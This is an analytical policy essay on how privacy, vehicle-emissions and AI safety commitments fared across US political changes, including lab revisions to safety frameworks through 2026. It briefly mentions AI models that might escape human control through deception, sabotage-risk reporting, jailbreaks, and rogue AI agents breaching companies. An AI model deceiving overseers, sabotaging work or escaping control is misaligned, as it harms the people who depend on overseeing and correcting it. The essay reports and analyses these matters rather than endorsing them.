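In October 2016, the FCC adopted a privacy rule that applied to many of the same companies. It required them to get customers' permission before using or sharing sensitive information such as browsing history. Congress disapproved the rule under the Congressional Review Act in March 2017, and Trump signed the resolution in April. The main requirements had not taken effect, so no provider had complied with them long enough to prefer keeping them.

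Comcast, AT&T and Verizon responded by promising not to sell customers' individual browsing histories. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, published a study of six internet providers. It found that several had promised not to sell personal data, yet let others use it and make money from it, and disclosed this only in the fine print. Such a company could truthfully say it had sold nothing, so it kept the wording of its commitment but not the substance.

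An AI lab could keep a promise in the same narrow way. If it promised not to release a model that fails a certain safety test, it could still give the model early to a few large customers, since early access is not a release.

The ban on similar rules has turned out to be narrower than it looked. In 2023 the FCC required telephone companies to report data breaches, although the disapproved 2016 privacy rule had contained similar requirements. An appeals court upheld the new requirements in 2025, reasoning that the 2016 rule as a whole had been much broader. The Regulatory Review calls this an initial, narrow reading, and other courts may disagree. Maine's 2019 privacy law for internet providers restored much of what Congress had removed, but only for people in Maine.

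### Carmakers between Washington and California

Carmakers are the best comparison for AI labs because they are few and large, and they have to commit money years before they know who will regulate them. They also responded to the same political changes in different ways.

The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards than the federal government if the EPA grants it a waiver. More than a dozen other states follow California's standards (Guillén, 2026, *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*). California got its first waiver for greenhouse gases in 2009 and another in 2013 for standards that tightened until model year 2025. The first Trump administration revoked the 2013 waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

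Carmakers had helped start this fight by asking the new Trump administration in early 2017 to reconsider Obama's federal standards. But in 2018 the administration proposed freezing the standards from model year 2021, which risked years of litigation with California and two sets of rules in the national market.

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW announced a compromise with California under which they would cut greenhouse-gas emissions from their new vehicles nationwide by 3.7% a year from model year 2022 to 2026. The final federal rule, in 2020, required only 1.5% a year. Over five model years, the cuts compound to about 17% under the compromise and about 7% under the federal rule. The real gap was smaller because credits for electric and other advanced vehicles could cover up to one percentage point of the 3.7% each year. In August 2020 the four companies and Volvo signed binding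 contracts on these terms.

The contracts were more durable than a pledge because California could enforce them and both sides benefited. The companies accepted stricter limits than federal rules required, and California agreed to treat companies that met those limits as complying with its own greenhouse-gas standards. The deal was also a hedge against political turnover, because cars take several years to design and models planned in 2019 would still be on sale under the next president.

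Foresight was only part of the reason the companies signed. Volkswagen was already investing heavily in electric cars after its diesel emissions scandal, so the agreement's terms probably cost it less than they would have cost Toyota. The companies that sign a strict agreement may be those that can comply at low cost.

In October 2019, General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined litigation in support of the Trump administration's effort to end California's authority. Each government pressured the companies that had sided with the other. The Justice Department investigated whether the first four signers had broken antitrust law by agreeing on emissions together, and closed the case in February 2020 without taking action. California stopped buying state vehicles from companies that did not recognize its authority.

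AI labs should worry most about the antitrust investigation. Competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel, and an administration that dislikes their reasons can use antitrust law against them. The carmakers later signed separate contracts with the state instead of one agreement with each other, and AI labs could make similar promises the same way.

### General Motors changes sides

On 23 November 2020, less than three weeks after the presidential election, General Motors withdrew from the litigation. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said the company's goals for electric vehicles matched those of Biden and California. Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and others followed in February 2021, soon after Biden took office.

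General Motors said in March 2020 that it would spend $20 billion on electric and self-driving vehicles by 2025. It raised the figure to $27 billion a few days before it changed its legal position. A company does not plan spending on this scale in two weeks, so the election probably explains the timing of these announcements better than it explains the investment. A legal position is easier to change, and General Motors had reason to want good relations with the next president.

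Biden's EPA tightened the federal standards again from model year 2023, so the contracts with California filled a gap of only a year or two. They achieved what the signers and the state wanted, but the signers never had to honor them for long while competitors could save money under looser rules.

### The federal action against California's standards

California's next set of standards required 35% of new cars to be electric or other zero-emission vehicles in model year 2026, rising to 100% by 2035. The EPA approved the standards by granting a waiver at the end of Biden's term. In 2025 Trump's EPA sent this waiver and two others, for trucks, to Congress as if they were rules. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what counts as a rule, and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the waivers were not rules. Congress disapproved all three anyway, and Trump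 signed the resolutions on 12 June.

Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's rules. General Motors had opposed California under Trump, dropped its opposition under Biden and resumed it when Trump returned. Politics only partly explains this. Electric cars were selling more slowly than carmakers had expected, and in many of the states that followed California they were far below 35% of sales. The standard was about to become very expensive for carmakers, and the change of government gave them a chance to escape it, which is the pattern that time inconsistency predicts.

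Removing the rules affected spending as well as lobbying. In October 2025 General Motors announced a $1.6 billion charge on its electric vehicle business, citing weaker emissions rules and the end of tax credits for buyers. In December Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion as it cut back its plans for electric models. Ford had signed the 2020 agreement, which ran only to model year 2026 and did not limit its plans for later years. Such losses make a firm want to wait before investing in response to new rules.

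Truck makers tested a binding agreement more directly. In 2023 the largest of them promised to meet California's truck standards whether or not anyone challenged the state's authority to set them, in exchange for more time and flexibility. The agreement was meant to survive the kind of change that came in 2025, when Congress blocked the standards. But that August, four of the companies sued to get out of it, arguing that California could not hold them to the blocked standards, and the Justice Department supported them. A contract with a state is evidently harder to leave than a pledge, because the companies had to go to court, but it is still vulnerable if the federal government takes their side.

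In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including the one from 2009. Guillén notes that with the federal limits already gone, ending these waivers would free carmakers from greenhouse-gas standards nationwide. California sued, and on 2 September Judge Beryl Howell blocked the move. She accused the EPA of "gamesmanship" for telling Congress the waivers were rules while ignoring what that label implied.

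Democrats will control both houses of Congress in January, so the fast route will be closed if the injunction lasts until then. The EPA could still try to revoke the waivers by ordinary rulemaking, as it did in 2019. California is challenging the three disapprovals from 2025 in a separate case. If it loses, the ban on similar rules could make it hard for even a Democratic president elected in 2028 to grant those waivers again.

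## What US federal AI safety policy lost and kept after January 2025

The US presidency has changed hands once since AI labs began making safety commitments, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden on 20 January 2025. By then the federal government had four kinds of AI safety policy in place: a reporting duty, a testing institute, written agreements with two labs, and a voluntary framework for managing risk. This single case can therefore show which policies went first, though not how often safety policies survive an election.

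### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110 neither banned any model nor required a license to release one. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies. What it mainly wanted from AI companies was information, and Biden used the Defense Production Act to compel them to provide it. According to the text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models. The reports had to cover:

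- plans for training such models, and how the company protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who held a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response

Until Commerce chose other thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need just under 12 days to pass the 10²⁶ threshold, so the government would usually have learned about a cluster before anyone had used it to train a reportable model.

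The testing duty was narrower than many summaries suggest, including Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, which describes the order as telling companies to perform safety tests. The section on reporting required companies to share the results of tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Until NIST wrote that guidance, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The section did not require companies to hold back a model that did badly.

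### The revocation and the order that followed

Trump promised at a 2023 rally to cancel the order, and the 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise, according to the Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration*. He revoked the order within hours of taking office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* lists the revocation as paragraph (ggg) of Executive Order 14148, the 59th of 78 items.

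Agencies had already finished much of their work when Trump rescinded the order. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* quotes Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying that the agencies had written their reports and anyone could still use them. The reports remained usable, but the rescission ended the companies' continuing duty to share information.

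Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179 to deal with what the revocation had left in place. The order (Federal Register, 2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance," gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, and required them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The new order did not replace the reporting duty in Biden's order.

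Some of Biden's requirements survived the review. Trump's order gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two of Biden's memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements, issued in April 2025, dropped much of the earlier language but still required agencies to test AI and assess its effects before using it for high-impact decisions.

### What ended and what continued

The reporting duty was the clearest loss. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. A final rule might not have lasted much longer than the order, because the next Congress could have cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act and barred the department from issuing a similar one later. Since the rule was never finished, a future president could still pursue a similar one.

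It is hard to say how much safety the country lost when the reports stopped. The Inquirer notes that little is publicly known about how these confidential exchanges worked in practice, so the government may have learned a lot from them or hardly anything.

The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of Biden's order, although the Washington Examiner had thought it might not. It survived because the order does not name it; the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, within days of the order, to carry out work the order had assigned. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* nevertheless credits the order with establishing the institute.

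In late 2024, companies including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM tried to protect the institute by writing to congressional leaders, asking them to make it permanent. Committees in both chambers had approved bills to do so, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing one. The institute therefore had no statute of its own when a hostile administration took office, which left its future to the Commerce secretary.

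For some months the future of the US AI Safety Institute looked poor. In February 2025 Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* relayed an Axios report that the administration was about to gut the institute through firings. In June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Platformer quotes Lutnick as saying that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

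Yet the center kept testing models. Axios lists an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and a request for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. Its leadership was less stable. In 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly director for four days before the administration pushed Burns out and appointed Chris Fall.

The institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also survived. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing test results and did not include the other frontier labs. By May 2026 the parties had renegotiated them to fit Trump's AI action plan. The announcement did not give the new terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are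 stronger or weaker.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems, predates Biden's order. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to write it, and NIST published it in January 2023. Biden's order only called for additions, including a companion guide to generative AI that NIST finished in July 2024. Trump's action plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but did not recommend scrapping it. The 2020 law left most of the framework's content to NIST, so it offered little protection against edits of this kind.

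### A change of policy without an election

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer recalls that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". In early May 2026 the same administration announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test their models before release. Five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, then had such agreements, up from two under Biden.

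In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Platformer, the White House came to see the model as a national security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, and the Defense Department was trying to cut its own ties with Anthropic over a contract.

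Platformer attributes the change of policy to Mythos. Its author discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, but a law firm's note on Mondaq also calls new model capabilities the catalyst for the order on AI that Trump signed in June.

Other explanations are possible. Sacks had recently left his job as AI adviser, so one of the strongest opponents of safety rules had less say. Data centers had also become unpopular with some of Trump's voters, and the midterms were six months away. A government may change course before an election because it fears losing.

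The content of the new policy suggests that Mythos was the main cause. The June order deals almost entirely with hacking, which Mythos was unusually good at. An administration that mainly wanted to please voters would more likely have started with data centers. The timing also fits, since the agreements came within about a month of the model. But Sacks's departure may well have made the change easier, and nothing in the public record rules that out.

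### The June 2026 order on testing before release

Some officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, and the order Trump signed on 2 June explicitly rules out anything similar for AI.

Trump postponed the order in May amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The delay seems to have changed the order very little. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

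The text of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by praising the removal of Biden's constraints on AI developers. It then sets up a process with much the same purpose as Biden's reports, which was to let the government learn what a powerful model can do before many people have it:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
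2. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

A company could tell whether Biden's order covered its model by counting the operations used to train it. Under Trump's order, it has to ask, because the threshold is secret. But Trump's order improves on Biden's by using a test of what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than the amount of computing used in training.

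Trump's June order covers fewer dangers than Biden's. Biden's definition of a powerful model included those that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or could escape human control through deception. The test in Trump's order concerns only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety (making models behave as people intend) to AI security (protecting against outside threats).

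The new order also gave CAISI no role by name. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they only have to consult the head of NIST. This is odd, since CAISI had just signed testing agreements with three more labs.

The order calls the framework voluntary, but the administration may have been prepared to go further. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. If officials can compel one company in this way, others may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

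### From the secret framework to December 2026

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not release the document, the measures it used or the date on which companies would start following the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than a month later the White House had still not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

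There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a list of what the government tests for might help attackers. But secrecy makes the commitments less durable. If outsiders don't know what the labs and the government agreed to, a later administration can let the arrangement lapse unnoticed, and nobody can show that a lab has stopped complying.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, carry out assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Published criteria would also help with turnover, because a new administration would have to change them openly.

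The White House accord of 29 September restored some of what the June order had left out. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers chemical as well as biological risks, and that the signers agreed their models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. His position on regulation was therefore still close to the one in his Paris speech.

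CAISI soon got its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably because Trump had switched to the term "super intelligence." Its work continued under the new name. In late October, Scale AI published a benchmark from a partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark as a way to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

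Control over AI policy was moving closer to the president in the same weeks. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 8 November the Associated Press revealed that officials at the testing center had been told to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). Closer ties to one president's staff make the next president more likely to distrust the center.

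None of these measures restores the mandatory reports that ended in January 2025.

### Britain and Canada

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the same month as Vance's speech. The government insisted that the institute's work would stay the same, though Tech Brew cites Politico's finding that some new wording on its website matched themes in the speech.

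A Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and it kept its name after Labour won the July 2024 election. It changed its name seven months later, still under Labour but within weeks of a change of president in Washington. The US election may therefore have affected the institute's public image more than the British one did, although the only evidence is the timing and a few phrases. The European Union dropped a proposed law on liability for AI harms in the same week as the name change, and its digital policy chief denied that this had anything to do with Vance.

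Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed before any election took place. The government introduced the bill in June 2022. It would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the systems' risks. The bill was still in committee when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which ends all unfinished government bills. Trudeau's Liberals won the election that April under Mark Carney and could have reintroduced the bill, but the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

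Canada's AI bill disappeared even though the same party stayed in power. A change of leader and a change of mood that had spread well beyond Canada were enough to end it. The country's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 and needed no new law, outlasted the bill.

### The election and the new model

Trump revoked the executive order on AI on his first day in office, but the voluntary testing agreements are still running, even though an executive order is formally harder to undo than a pledge. This is probably because he had promised voters he would cancel the order, while hardly anyone outside the field had heard of the agreements. That fits Freitas-Groff's finding that policies last longer when people stop paying attention to them.

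This case doesn't show that voluntary agreements are the more durable form, because these two required little of the companies and gave the government access it had no reason to refuse. An agreement that obliged a lab to delay a profitable model might have ended much sooner. The case also doesn't show how a federal statute on frontier AI would have fared, because there wasn't one.

The center's survival was useful, but to a limited degree. When Mythos appeared, CAISI already had experienced testers and working agreements with two labs, so adding three more took only weeks. Without the center, the government would probably have started later, but it would still have had the NSA, which now leads on hacking, the danger that worried officials most. The center matters more for biological and chemical risks, which the June order does not address.

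Elections and events seem to have decided different things. Mythos led the administration to want to examine models before release, a shift that took about a month and involved no change of party. The 2024 election probably decided what form the examination would take. The Defense Production Act was still law in June 2026, so Trump could have restored mandatory reporting with a signature, but he chose a voluntary framework. A Democratic president facing the same model would very likely have kept the earlier reporting requirement, including its coverage of biological weapons and loss of control.

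## What AI labs changed in their safety commitments, and why

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but did not cancel the voluntary commitments that companies had made to Biden's White House. The companies said in 2023 that they intended to follow these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. No federal regulation has replaced them, so they formally remain in effect. Judging whether the new president made a difference requires knowing how well the companies kept the commitments before he took office.

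### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments, using what each had published by 31 December 2024, 20 days before Trump took office. Apple was the last to sign, in July 2024.

They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company gets a point only if its own public documents show that it did what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

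The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for this commitment in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but the higher figure cannot be right. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven companies earned none and no company earned all three, so the total was at most 10 points, or 20.8%. A total of 8 points would give the 17% in the abstract.

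These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores the same as a company with no security, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they guard model weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. The scoring can also be too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%.

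No one seems to have repeated the audit since Trump took office. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the indicators, so a repeat wouldn't show much unless a company lost several. Even then, the company might only have stopped publishing information about its practices, not changed them. The indicator for sharing information with the government probably held up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and those agreements survived the change of president.

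### Google ends its ban on weapons work

On 4 February 2025, 15 days after the inauguration, Google removed from its AI principles a list of applications it had said it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the new principles, Google replaced this ban with promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

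Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

The history of Google's ban does not suggest a political cause for its removal, although the timing does. Google adopted the ban in June 2018, during Trump's first term, after thousands of employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. It dropped the ban during his second term.

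Government contracts explain more of Google's decision than Trump's victory does. OpenAI had deleted its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024, when Biden was president. Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election. By February 2025, Google's ban was keeping it out of business that its competitors had already decided to seek. Trump's victory may have affected when Google acted, since the White House was now unlikely to criticize it, but Google would probably have dropped the ban under Kamala Harris too.

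Google DeepMind also published a new version of its safety framework that day, in which it wrote that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Similar conditions soon appeared elsewhere.

### Anthropic takes down a page

In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website without announcing the change. Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing where its work matched them.

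Anthropic removed a list of its promises from its website, but there is no sign that it stopped keeping any of them. This is the smallest of the changes, yet it may be the most political, because the list had Biden's name attached to it and a company gains nothing technically or commercially by hiding promises it means to keep. A careless website redesign would explain the removal equally well, and nobody outside Anthropic can rule that out.

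Even if a company continues a practice, deleting the page that describes it makes it harder to show later that the company has broken a commitment, because audits like the one by Wang and colleagues rely on companies' own documents.

### OpenAI makes an exception for rivals

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company rates a model's danger and what it must do at each level. Under this version, OpenAI would release only models that it rated "medium" or lower. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

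This part of the change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after OpenAI had added safeguards. The company could already release a dangerous model if its safeguards were strong enough. The main change in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a clause that lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

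According to The Decoder, OpenAI can use this clause only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI also promised to announce publicly when it uses the clause. The announcement is a useful check, but the limit on overall risk is weak. Once a rival's dangerous system is on the market, anyone who wants to misuse such a system can already get one, so OpenAI could argue that releasing a second adds very little risk. It could make the same argument about almost any model that was not the first of its kind.

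Competition is the obvious explanation for the clause about competitors. The Decoder adds that the revision came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which also suggests that the company was rushing.

Politics may have influenced a different part of the revision. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would address persuasion through its terms of service, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced because the worst case in the 2023 version was a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. The new administration was hostile to work on misinformation, a related subject, so a company that wanted to stay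 on good terms with it had reason to drop the category. But there is no direct evidence that OpenAI dropped it for this reason.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most important revision is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, that the new version removes this language and, with it, the pause commitment.

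The old promise was always conditional. A footnote in the first version, from September 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. On 15 October 2024 Anthropic broadened this escape clause to cover a rival that was only on track to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It made this change three weeks before the presidential election, when Biden was in office and the race was close, so it did not yet know who would govern.

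Version 3.0 went further by changing the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would often lead to the same result if every company knew what the others were doing. But Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. When Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, the new rule doesn't require the strict safeguards that the old one did.

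Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had in place, but gave up its commitment to a future level of security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing its models. It now only recommends that level for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. Williams and Freund value both, but note that the reports resemble what California and the European Union already expect from developers, so the law may have required some of this anyway.

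### Loosening promises just before they apply

Anthropic's own records show a pattern that has little to do with elections. Its safety policy once set a threshold at models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

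Similarly, on 14 May 2025 Anthropic revised its next security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard.

Anthropic gave plausible technical reasons both times. On insiders, it argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though its policy didn't require one. Still, the timing is somewhat suspicious, because Anthropic loosened each rule just as the rule was about to apply. Nothing relevant changed in Washington in either two-week period. Time inconsistency predicts this pattern, and a study that looked only for changes around elections would miss it.

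### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at length. One of his arguments is that the promise to pause was distorting Anthropic's judgment. If declaring a model dangerous would force the company to stop for a long time, its staff are under great pressure to conclude that the model is safe. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think the staff made unreasonable decisions. He argues that Anthropic can be more honest in its reports now that less depends on the conclusion.

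Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic could not have met the old requirements in time. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building models within two years that would need protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection without halting development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

This second argument cannot justify the change by itself. A promise to pause if safeguards are not ready matters only when the safeguards are hard to build, so that difficulty is a reason to have the promise. Karnofsky also has to show that pausing alone would do no good, and he offers two reasons.

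Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused, companies close behind it would treat the pause as an opportunity, and governments would not take it as a warning because the evidence of danger is too unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with biological weapons was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a company that paused in this situation to look alarmist.

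The last point depends on politics, since a government that was already worried would need less convincing. Karnofsky acknowledges this and regrets the political environment, but denies that it prompted the revision. By Karnofsky's account, the prospects for regulation were already known to be poor, and the main motive was to fix a badly designed policy. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time to work on the policy. That is a simpler explanation for the timing than a reaction to Trump, who also took office that January.

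Strict regulation had also looked unlikely before Trump won. In September 2024 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill much stricter than the one he signed a year later. Anthropic published version 3.0 at the height of its dispute with the Defense Department, but it had already been working on the rewrite for a year.

### The critics

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The charge is serious because Anthropic has already benefited from such promises. Amodei writes that many of its recruits joined because the company was known for one responsible practice or another. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that its commitments were binding.

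Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risk. Doing so in breach of a pause commitment would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, but a Risk Report that admits the risk while defending the release will cause much less trouble. Other companies may also weaken their commitments without publishing such reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If the underlying problem is that no company can safely slow down alone, they think Anthropic should have been pressing governments much harder for rules that apply to every company.

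They nevertheless ended up more favorable than they began, mainly because they think it is better to be honest than to leave in place a promise one won't follow. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, which is fair, but they underrate the effect of a promise that everyone suspects will be broken. A company that expects to be embarrassed by breaking its word still has a reason to build the safeguards in time. Karnofsky credits the old policy with this effect on Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

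### The safety index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, regularly grades AI companies on safety. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

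The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

The institute is not a neutral judge. In 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its panel includes researchers who are seriously worried about advanced AI, among them Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, including Mistral, which complained that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safeguards.

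A different panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about pause commitments depends less on who the reviewers are, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. Those documents support the finding for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it groups together very different changes, since Anthropic removed a promise and OpenAI added an exception to one.

All four companies loosened their commitments, even though their relations with the White House differed greatly. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had spent months in conflict with the administration, while Meta was on good terms with it. If companies had loosened their commitments to please Trump, Anthropic should have been the last to do so. The four companies are rivals, which favors competition as the explanation. But the result would look much the same if the federal government's lack of interest in regulation had made all of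 them more relaxed.

### Why the dates settle so little

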